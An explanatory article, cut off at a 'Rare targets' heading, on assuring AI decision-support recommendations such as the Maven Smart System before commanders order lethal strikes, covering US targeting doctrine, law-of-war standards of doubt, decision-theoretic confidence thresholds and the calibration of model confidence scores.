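# Assuring military AI recommendations before commanders act on them

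## What is an AI recommendation to a commander, and what does assuring it mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for military equipment, rank possible targets, match weapons to them and estimate how many civilians an attack might harm. Such software is called an AI decision-support system. It analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations, but does not apply force. A recommendation proposes a target, a priority, a weapon or a course of action for a person to accept or reject. Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, such as helping a commander decide whom to attack.

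OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a simple example of an AI recommendation from a 2020 US Army exercise. At a command post in North Carolina, an AI program scanned satellite images, identified a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm the choice. They confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. A real campaign involves many more steps between the image and the launch.

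### From sensor data to strike order

The US sequence appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the targeting doctrine for operations in which the services fight together. Suppose a satellite photographs a vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, under a camouflage net.

Detection produces a labeled shape, and identification turns it into a claim about what the object is, whose it is and what it does. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can pick up, from its functional ones, which analysts mostly cannot observe directly and often have to infer. This distinction matters for AI because a camera records the outline of a vehicle or building, while the case for attacking it may depend on what people do with it.

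Staff who think the vehicle is worth attacking nominate it for further work. They open an electronic target folder for the intelligence, planning and legal information, and move the vehicle to a list of candidates once the folder meets set standards. The joint force commander may then ask intelligence agencies to vet targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies, so the check aimed most directly at mistaken identity reaches only targets that someone already has doubts about. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander.

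During validation, a board or similar body checks every candidate target against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may attack. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

A specialist called a weaponeer then works out which weapon, and how many, would have the desired effect. Computer models already did part of this job before the current wave of AI, predicting damage from inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the weapon's angle of fall. The Joint Chiefs caution that each estimate holds for one pairing of weapon and target under particular conditions, and that minor variations can make it inaccurate. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and property. If they expect it to exceed a set threshold, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or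 the President, and doctrine rules out deciding by numbers alone. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction for targeting at unit level, still includes this estimate of harm in target development. Military lawyers advise on the law and the rules of engagement.

Finally, the commander approves, changes or rejects a prioritised list of targets, and orders go out to the units. By then the launcher is one entry among many, and the commander normally receives a briefing on other people's analysis.

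| Step | Where AI can enter | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks and labels objects in images | Imagery analyst |
| Identification | Compares the object with signals, databases and reports | Intelligence analyst |
| Nomination | Sorts and ranks possible targets | Targeting staff |
| Vetting and validation | Summarises the target folder; searches the no-strike list | Intelligence agencies; validation board |
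| Weapon choice | Pairs the target with munitions and a nearby unit | Weaponeer and planners |
| Civilian-harm estimate | Calculates likely harm for each option | Certified estimator |
| Legal advice | Supplies the summaries and estimates in the file | Military lawyer |
| Approval | Presents ranked targets or courses of action | Commander |

Public accounts of US operations document the use of AI in detecting and ranking targets and in choosing weapons. The table's entry for estimating civilian harm is based on a hypothetical case in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. The entry for vetting and validation is only a plausible use of the same tools.

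In the imagined case, analysts ask a system for targets and receive a ranked list, with confidence levels, sources and a harm estimate for each entry. One target then prepares to move, which leaves less time to decide. An analyst asks for new options that use only the forces already on station, and the system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and gives a revised harm estimate. The officers now have to weigh the target's possible escape against the added danger to civilians, using an estimate the system has only just produced.

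At that moment they have passed from deliberate targeting, in which staff have time to plan for a target, to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that come up too late to be planned for and plans that have to change. Dynamic targeting usually takes place within the current 24 hours and has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most things that move. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general intelligence standards to both kinds of targeting, but accept that there may be less information on file about a dynamic target. Where a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, coordination and approval can take very little time. A recommendation may go through fewer separate checks, and faster ones, than it would in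 a planned strike.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and two kinds of model

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, while a decision-support system only proposes actions. US policy reflects this distinction, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drew the same distinction when he told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has structured the choice before the human considers it.

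Hegseth's statement and their objection can both be true. A commander may be free to reject any of ten proposed targets but never learn of an eleventh site that mattered more, or of a report that would have ruled out one of the ten.

The errors to expect depend on the type of model. An image classifier assigns labels from a fixed set, such as "tank" or "truck", to a picture or part of one. An object detector also marks where each object is. A wrong label is a definite error, so testers can show the model pictures whose contents they know and count its mistakes. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, generates text, such as a summary of a hundred reports or a list of targets ranked by importance. Nobody can list all its possible answers in advance. A summary can mislead by leaving out one sentence, and two competent officers might rank the same targets differently, so testers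 have no obvious answer key.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) warns that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications, which can make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models do not exist. One recommendation can combine a classifier's label, a paragraph from a language model, a blast calculation and a guess about where the enemy will go next. Evidence that the blast calculation is sound does not make the guess about the enemy more reliable.

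### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System puts most of these functions on one screen. Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* calls it the US military's primary AI operating system. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video for possible militant hideouts. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected, and Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over the work. The current platform resulted from exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps ran with technology companies. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* covers these exercises.

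Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, its three core functions are generating targets, matching munitions with them and assessing the damage afterwards. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposes how to attack. Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes him saying that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" for this. In September, Croxton (2026) summarised the number as "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

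Accounts differ on what the language model inside Maven does. Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, became part of Palantir's platform in late 2024. Defense One, relying on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, reports that Claude does not directly recommend targets but coordinates Maven's other modules and works as a sophisticated interface. It also reports that the data fusion and damage assessment functions are older than any language model. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Several unnamed sources told Lyngaas that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets.

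No official source settles whether the language model ranks targets or only serves as an interface. If it ranks targets, its rankings need their own evidence. An interface that decides which module to query and how to word the result would also need evidence, because those decisions affect what the commander reads. The language model can also be replaced. By May 2026 the US government had barred Anthropic from military work, and other companies, including OpenAI, were to take over its role.

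The number of Maven users has grown very quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to cover thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command had Maven. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (quoted in Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence of October 1 opened the system to the whole Marine Corps. NATO bought it in 2025 for its operational headquarters and declared it fully ready in June 2026, although Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*.

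Its largest known use is Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. These are the official figures:

- In the first 96 hours US forces found and bombed over 2,000 separate targets with Maven's help, according to defence officials cited by Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The officials also put the system's daily reading at about 6 million pages of text.
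- The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. Stanley later said that Maven "helped" strike 13,000.

In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that Maven uses more than 179 data feeds and that its capacity rose from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had language models.

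These numbers count different things. The official totals average about 500 strikes a day over the first four days and 340 a day over all 38 days. Manson's figure of 5,000 a day is ten times the higher rate, so it can only describe targets that the system processes. "Helped" could mean that Maven found the target or that someone looked at its map. No official has said how many recommendations staff rejected, or how many of the accepted ones were wrong. The published figures therefore show that the military relies heavily on Maven, but not how well it works, because the White House total would be 13,000 strikes whether the error rate was one in a thousand or one in twenty.

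An earlier CSET study, quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, described the ultimate goal as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

### Confidence, competence and assurance

"Confidence" can mean three things here. A confidence score is the number a system attaches to an output to express how likely it is to be right, such as the "92%" beside a suspected launcher. A commander's belief in the output can be strong for good or bad reasons. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Justified confidence is the degree of trust that evidence and a sound argument support, which may differ from both the score and the commander's belief.

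The model's score, the officer's trust in it, and the evidence justifying them can easily fail to match. Suppose the model that gives the launcher a 92% score was trained on pictures of deserts, and this launcher is in a snowy forest. The score may still be high, and an officer may believe it because the system has worked well for weeks. Unless someone has tested the model on snow and forest, there is very little to justify either the score or the officer's trust.

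Competence is demonstrated ability to do a stated task to a stated standard under stated conditions. "The model finds missile launchers" states a task but no standard or conditions. "The model finds nine launchers in ten in clear daytime images of open desert, with at most one false alarm per hundred images" states all three, so testers could confirm or refute it. A system's operating envelope is the set of tasks, places, data and conditions for which testers have shown it to be competent. Competence can also belong to a person, or to a person and a system working together, which is why CSET recommends examinations for people who operate decision-support systems in lethal operations and regular certification for their units. It also recommends that commanders set limits on the time, place and context of use.

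Test and evaluation is the collection and judgement of evidence about how a system behaves and performs. Assurance uses that evidence to determine which uses of the system are justified, in which theatre, by whom and within what limits. This reasoning can take the form of an assurance case, a structured document that ties each claim about the system to its evidence. Some of Maven's formal assurance arrangements lag behind its deployment. A Pentagon memo of March 9, 2026, nine days into the Iran campaign, ordered Maven's conversion into a program of record, meaning an established programme with stable funding. According to Bloomberg (2026), the memo presented rigorous testing and evaluation standards, and clear lines of accountability for performance, as things the new status would enable, although Maven was already helping to choose targets. Maven may well have passed tests before the memo.

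Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas he would expect investigators of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved. A commander has to answer that question before a strike, usually without having seen the system's test results. How much justified confidence must the commander have before an AI recommendation may inform a lethal decision, and what evidence could provide it?

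## How sure must a commander be before ordering a lethal strike?

The law of war does not set a percentage of certainty that a commander must reach before ordering an attack. The commander must honestly and reasonably believe, on the information available, that the target is lawful, and must take feasible steps to check. Governments sometimes require more as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether the legal standard can be expressed as a number, but armies that use AI need something close to one, because testers have to measure the software against a stated standard.

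### What the law requires when there is doubt

Most of the rules come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes it as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The treaty binds 174 states but not the United States. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) notes that the US still generally accepts the treaty's main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

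Forces may attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank contributes by its nature, but a house does so only while the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military purposes. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

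Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers schools, houses, places of worship and other objects that normally have a civilian purpose. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using one of these for military action must presume that the enemy is not.

Read literally, these articles would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have never fought that way. Voss (2023) writes in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* that no authority or scholar currently defends the literal reading. The remaining question is how much doubt should rule out an attack.

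The usual answer is a test of reasonableness, often called the reasonable-commander test. Michael Schmitt quotes two versions in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled out attacking a person when "it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and information. A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the limit at the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker in the same position hold back.

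Judges applying this test look at what the commander knew at the time, so a strike that kills civilians by mistake can still be lawful. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, writes in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025) that the assessment also covers information commanders "reasonably should have" had. If an army's own testers had found that an AI model confuses fuel lorries with missile launchers, a commander who never asked about the model's weaknesses would have trouble defending a mistaken strike on a lorry as reasonable.

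Commanders are often unsure what someone is doing or who he is. Schmitt and Schauss give the examples of a person digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb, and an armed man walking towards an insurgent camp, who may belong to the group or may carry a gun because the area is lawless. An image classifier could be right 99% of the time about "person with a rifle" and still give the commander very little help in judging whether the man is an insurgent.

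Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

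### The American position since 2023

The Pentagon interprets these rules in its Law of War Manual. In the 2016 version, it denied that the law presumed anyone to be a civilian or that any rule inhibited commanders from acting on the available information in doubtful cases. The drafters feared that such a presumption would encourage defenders to mix with civilians, according to a passage Nasu and Watts quote in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, published by Articles of War.

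In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. They may still attack despite some doubt, as long as they decide in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. When it announced the revision, the Pentagon stressed that commanders can still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

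The Manual defines good faith as "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective. This definition alone would excuse any sincere mistake, however careless. But the next lines refer to professional judgement and to what is reasonable in the circumstances, so Voss concludes that a commander's belief must be both sincere and reasonable. Voss also reports a warning by another commentator, Geoff Corn, that readers could take the passage as setting a purely subjective test, or as leaving so much discretion that it cancels the presumption.

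Relevant circumstances include the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The Manual gives no weights for them. Voss thinks that the evidence a commander needs is in theory the same as before 2023, but that the starting point has changed. The starting point affects how officers treat a vehicle that a decision-support system labels "unknown". If they have no other information, the vehicle stays protected.

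### Near certainty and reasonable certainty

Governments can require more certainty than the law does. Schmitt gives "near certainty" as the standard for US counterterrorism strikes and cites "reasonable certainty" from a rules-of-engagement card for Iraq. The British manual on the law of armed conflict refers to doubt instead of certainty and uses the phrase "substantial doubt".

The difference between the two American phrases makes sense given who applies them. Planners of a counterterrorism strike may be able to watch a house for days and abandon the plan if they remain unsure, while a soldier who read a card before going on patrol may have only seconds to decide. Neither phrase specifies a percentage, so two officers could both claim "near certainty" when one means 90% and the other 99%.

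A commander who strikes with less than near certainty may therefore disobey policy without breaking the law of war. A government can also relax its policy by issuing a new one, which it cannot do with a treaty. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a group of military lawyers preparing for large-scale combat who favour commanders' discretion and speed over policy limits added to the law. If their view prevails, the stricter standards would not apply in a major war, where staff would probably rely on AI most. An assurance team that designs its tests around "near certainty" should ask whether that standard will still apply when commanders use the system in war.

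### Can doubt be a number?

If a government banned strikes below 95% certainty, soldiers could understand the rule, testers could work towards it, and investigators could check afterwards whether a commander had followed it. The rule would also address a moral worry. A farmer whom officers mistake for an insurgent leader has as strong a claim to his life as one they mistake for a foot soldier, so it seems unfair to accept weaker evidence against him because a leader would be a more valuable target.

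Schmitt considers a single threshold too simple. Soldiers taking fire from a window cannot be as confident as planners can be after a week of surveillance. A single threshold would either let the planners bomb a house on thin evidence or leave the soldiers unable to defend themselves. ICRC guidance that Schmitt quotes also ties the required certainty to the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the forces or to protected people.

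In Articles of War, he instead proposes a threshold that varies with the stakes, so that a commander may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. He compares this with the rule of proportionality, which already permits more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. The danger is that the officers who estimate a target's value are the ones who want to strike it. A vague rumour that a top general is in a house could then justify an attack that nobody would order against a corporal on the same evidence.

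Schmitt's partial answer is to discount the target's value for uncertainty. Suppose officers are 60% sure the general is there, the bomb has an 80% chance of killing him, and his death has a 50% chance of disrupting the enemy's plans (these figures are invented). Multiplying the three leaves 24% of the target's original value. The rumour then counts for much less, but only if the officers are honest about all three numbers. Schmitt and Schauss write their approach as formulae but warn against using them mechanically. They name no threshold and leave that to the reasonable commander.

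Voss goes further and argues that nobody could set levels of doubt before an operation, because what is reasonable depends on the particular circumstances. Voss also argues that, in practice, officers cannot attach numbers to advantages and risks, so they decide by intuition and experience. A stronger argument for the same view is that some doubt is about the law. Lawyers still dispute how long a civilian's direct participation in hostilities lasts, so two officers could agree on everything a man did yesterday but disagree on whether they may attack him today, and no probability would settle the disagreement. At an expert session summarised in Woodcock (2023), *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, Neil Davison of the ICRC made the related point that an algorithm detecting the shape of a tank provides only a "technical proxy" for the legal judgement about attacking it at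 that moment.

But a commander who refuses to state in numbers how sure they must be still takes a risk with every uncertain strike, and nobody else can tell how large it is. Voss concedes that cognitive biases may lead intuitive decision-makers to weigh doubt wrongly. Software also requires someone to choose the score at which a vehicle appears on the screen as a possible target. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the same session, asked what level of accuracy is sufficient and what armies should compare it with. She warned that if others cannot answer, the designers will have to.

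The case against numerical thresholds is strongest for a single strike, where so much depends on context and legal judgement. It is much weaker for a tool that staff will use thousands of times, because whoever approves the tool accepts some rate of error, even if they don't write it down.

### A formula for the threshold

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a simple way to relate how sure a commander must be to the harm a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, C1 the harm from wrongly striking, and C2 the harm from wrongly holding fire.

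If the commander strikes, the target is unlawful with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the commander holds fire, the target was lawful with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C2. Striking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and dividing by C1 + C2 gives the rule:

strike only if p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

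| Wrongly striking is worse than wrongly holding fire by a factor of | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

The table can also be read in reverse, from a confidence threshold to the judgment it implies. An officer who would strike when 80% sure is acting as if a mistaken strike were only four times as bad as a missed opportunity. Many officers who are comfortable with the 80% threshold might not want to endorse that ratio.

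The lawyers disagree largely about the ratio of C1 to C2. A fixed threshold keeps the ratio the same in every case. Schmitt lets it vary. If a launcher is about to fire on a barracks, so that holding fire would do almost five times the harm it otherwise would, a ratio of 19 falls to about 4 and the required certainty drops from 95% to 80%. Those who reject numbers doubt that anyone can measure a dead family and an escaped launcher on the same scale, and the formula does not remove that doubt.

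The formula also sets no minimum level of confidence. If holding fire would do three times as much harm as a mistaken strike, the required confidence is only 25%, and the commander would be attacking people who were probably civilians. This conflicts with the presumption in the Manual. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman argued that the presumption should hold, at a minimum, where most of the evidence points to civilian status or the officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. A commander could use the formula only to require more confidence than the law does.

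### What the formula leaves out

#### Waiting

The formula compares only striking and not striking, but a commander can often wait and look again. Suppose p is 96%, the bar is 95%, and C1 is 19 times C2. Striking is the better of these two choices, with an expected loss of 0.04 × 19 = 0.76 if C2 is set to 1. Now suppose a drone could settle the question in ten minutes, with a 10% chance that the target escapes meanwhile. The expected loss from waiting is 0.96 × 0.10, or about 0.1, roughly an eighth of the loss from striking at once. Striking at once would be better only if the chance of escape were above 79%. A less reliable drone would narrow the gap, but waiting may still be better even when p is above the bar.

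Voss asks for clearer guidance on this point and distinguishes the time officers need to gather more information from the time they have before the advantage or the danger changes. The US Army has recommended "tactical patience" to reduce civilian casualties, as the ICRC points out in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on AI in military decision-making.

#### The duty to verify

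Under Article 57, a commander must often take a second look, however confident they are. A commander who is 97% sure and has a drone overhead must still use it if that is feasible. The Manual's examples of feasible precautions include observing the target from the air and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals or when new information arrives. Such reviews matter for AI systems that draw on stored target lists, because an entry can stay the same for years after the building's use has changed.

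The duty to do what is "feasible" also has limits. Voss describes the American standard as one of diligence, which takes account of other demands on time and equipment. Voss expects those demands to be severe in large-scale combat. Staff who see a high confidence score might want to send their only drone elsewhere. Whether they may do so depends on what else the drone is needed for and how reliable the score is.

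#### Proportionality

The probability p concerns only whether the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so a commander who is certain that a vehicle is a tank may still have to leave it alone because it stands in a crowded market. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) links intelligence analysis to separate judgements about the military objective, proportionality and precautions, so a system that helps with one of them may not help with another.

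Commanders can also reduce the harm from mistakes instead of raising their confidence. Trumbull imagines an autonomous weapon that recognises armoured vehicles 99% of the time but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. Its operators could use it only at night, when the buses are empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where most of them are parked. The weapon would then encounter far fewer buses and be far less likely to kill a child, even though it would be no better at telling a bus from an armoured vehicle. The limits on time and place that CSET recommends for decision-support systems could work similarly.

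#### Scale

A commander who is 95% sure that a strike is right has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. Lyngaas reports that retired general Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command, said it had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". At a thousand strikes a day, 95% certainty would produce about 50 errors daily, and 99% would produce about ten. For the White House's figure of 13,000 targets in Iran, the total at 95% would be about 650. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real error rate.

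There are good reasons to think that scale matters in practice, although the formula implies that if each strike is worth its risk, so are a thousand. The formula treats p as known, but officers who use the same model share its mistakes. If the model is overconfident about one type of building, hundreds of strikes will fall below the threshold while every officer believes that theirs met it. Speed also limits verification. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and the same drones, analysts and lawyers are needed to check them all. Davison asked at the 2023 session whether international humanitarian law sets a speed limit. It sets no explicit one, but a pace that rules out otherwise feasible checks is hard to reconcile with Article 57.

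Each commander approves only a small share of the strikes, so no single commander sees the total number of errors. The people who authorise a system for a whole campaign do see it, so they should decide before the campaign begins how many errors are tolerable.

### Different uses need different levels

The consequences of being wrong depend on what staff do next, so the required confidence should too. The ratios below are invented, and a real army would have to justify its own.

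| Use of the AI output | Cost of acting on a wrong output (C1) | Cost of ignoring a right one (C2) | C1 : C2 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing a sensor | A few minutes of drone time | Nobody looks at a real launcher | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Nominating a target | Hours of staff work, and some chance that later checks miss the error | Staff never consider a real target | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Confirming identity before a strike | An attack on civilians | A lawful target escapes | 19 : 1 | 95% |

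A system that is right only one time in ten could thus be very useful for pointing cameras but would be unacceptable for confirming a target's identity. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, made a similar distinction at the session that Woodcock summarises. When AI detects objects in satellite images, the information passes through people who can catch its errors. Far fewer people can catch an error before it takes effect when AI selects actions.

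The low standards depend on those later checks. If analysts forward nearly every nomination and the validation board trusts the analysts, the nomination in effect confirms the target and must meet the standard for confirmation. The ICRC warns that one complex system can merge several steps that people used to take separately, until the user can only approve or reject a finished plan. An army cannot then justify a 50% standard by pointing to reviews that no longer take place. Cueing errors also matter, because a drone that follows a false lead is not watching anything else.

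Estimates of civilian harm need different treatment because they are quantities. If the system predicts two deaths and the true figure might be anything from none to nine, planners need to know how far wrong the estimate could be, and in which direction, rather than whether it is right. If underestimating by one death is 19 times as bad as overestimating by one, the same reasoning as before leads planners to use a figure that the true toll has only a 5% chance of exceeding. In this example, that might be seven deaths instead of two. The treaty refers to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, so planning on the higher figure would be a policy choice rather than a treaty requirement. At the very least, the commander should see the range as well as the best guess.

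### The requirement applies to all the evidence together

The legal test is what a commander could reasonably conclude from all the available information. AI output is one part of that information, along with intercepted messages, drone footage, informants' reports and whatever the analysts know about the area. So even if the bar for confirming identity is 95%, an AI system does not have to reach 95% by itself. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders who have to assess many sources, but considers it unlikely that relying solely on one system's output would satisfy commanders' legal obligation. It recommends designs that let users cross-check the output against another source.

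Weak evidence can add up. Suppose that an AI detection, together with what officers know about the area, justifies 80% confidence that a vehicle under a net is a missile launcher, or odds of 4 to 1. Analysts then find an intercepted message that is nine times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 36 to 1, or about 97%. The detection fell well short of the required confidence, but the detection and the message together meet it.

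Evidence can also lower the odds. If drone footage then shows irrigation pipes under the net, and these are ten times as likely with a farm lorry as with a launcher, the odds of a launcher fall to 3.6 to 1, or 78%. A commander who looked only at the AI output and the message would have attacked.

The multiplication is valid only if the items are independent. If an analyst read the message as a reference to a launcher because the software had already drawn a box labelled "launcher" on the map, the message adds little, and the correct figure may be close to the original 80%. This is a risk with platforms such as Maven, where two symbols that agree may come from a single source. Officers need to know where each item came from and whether the person who interpreted it had seen the others.

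Commanders also need to know what each confidence figure refers to. The ICRC gives the example of a possible future system that reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank that poses a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The figure could combine a 95% chance that the vehicle is a tank with a 90% chance that a tank in that place is a threat, since the two multiply to about 85%. It could also reflect near certainty about the tank and a rough guess about the threat. A closer look at the vehicle would help in the first case but do almost nothing in the second. The 85% does not cover the choice of artillery in either case, so a commander would be wrong to read it as confidence in the whole recommendation.

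## What does the system's confidence score tell a commander?

A confidence score shows how highly a model rates one output relative to the alternatives. It is also the probability that the output is right, but only if someone has checked that scores match how often outputs are right in similar conditions. Even then, it can mislead a commander who is looking for something rare or who sees only the highest scores.

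### Where the number comes from

An image classifier computes a raw number z for each label in its set. A standard formula called the softmax turns these numbers into scores:

score of label i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j)

Suppose a model with three labels gives a vehicle raw scores of 4 for "launcher", 1 for "fuel lorry" and 0 for "bus". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The model divides each exponential by that total, so "launcher" gets about 94% and the three percentages always add up to 100%. If the picture shows a combine harvester, the model still has to split 100% between launcher, lorry and bus.

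Developers train an image classifier on labelled pictures, adjusting it to raise the score of the correct label. A large network can keep raising those scores after it has stopped improving on new pictures. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of language models working with incomplete clinical information, describes modern neural networks in general as often overconfident.

A language model generates text piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece. Multiplying these gives the probability of a particular wording, which is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. For example, probability is split between "It is a launcher" and "the vehicle is a missile launcher" although they mean the same thing. Users therefore usually ask the model to state how sure it is as a percentage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the computed probability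 and the stated percentage are not interchangeable, since either can closely match how often the model is right while the other does not.

The percentage a model states is generated text, like the rest of its answer. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind their stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the wording of the question also affects confidence, though less in larger models. Two officers could ask about the same vehicle in different words and get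 different percentages.

On a platform that combines classifiers and language models, the number beside a target might be a classifier's score or a confidence estimate generated by a language model as text, and officers can't tell which by looking at it.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, for every score s, the share of correct outputs among those with that score is also s:

Pr(correct | score = s) = s

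Testers rarely have enough cases to check each value of s, so they sort outputs into bands. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average score and share correct in each band, averaged over the bands and weighted by their size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in band b − share correct in band b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in band b, and N is the total. Suppose testers check 1,000 vehicle identifications, with these invented results:

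| Score band | Outputs | Average score | Correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–69% | 200 | 65% | 130 (65%) | 0 | 0 |
| 80–89% | 300 | 85% | 225 (75%) | 10 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 500 | 95% | 400 (80%) | 15 | 7.5 |

The system's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence scores and its actual accuracy, is 10.5 percentage points. A commander who requires 95% confidence before a strike would care mainly about the top confidence band, where the gap is 15 points. If the scores in that band were accurate, the system would have made 25 errors in 500 identifications, but it made 100.

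Scores with a low ECE can also be useless. In this example 755 of the 1,000 outputs were correct, so software that put 75.5% beside every vehicle would have an ECE of zero but would not help anyone choose between them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about constant scores. Testers therefore also measure how well scores separate correct outputs from wrong ones. AUROC, a common measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation.

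All these measures require knowing the correct answer. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* observes that operators can in principle verify a classifier's identification of an enemy vehicle, but that language models used for intelligence analysis and planning pose a different challenge. If a system gives a plan a 70% chance of success and the commander rejects it, nobody will find out whether the plan would have worked. Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare it to tossing a fair coin. After enough tosses, one can be sure that heads comes up half the time and still be unable to predict the next toss. Similarly, the best possible forecast might give only a 50% chance that a convoy will take a particular road.

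### Rare targets

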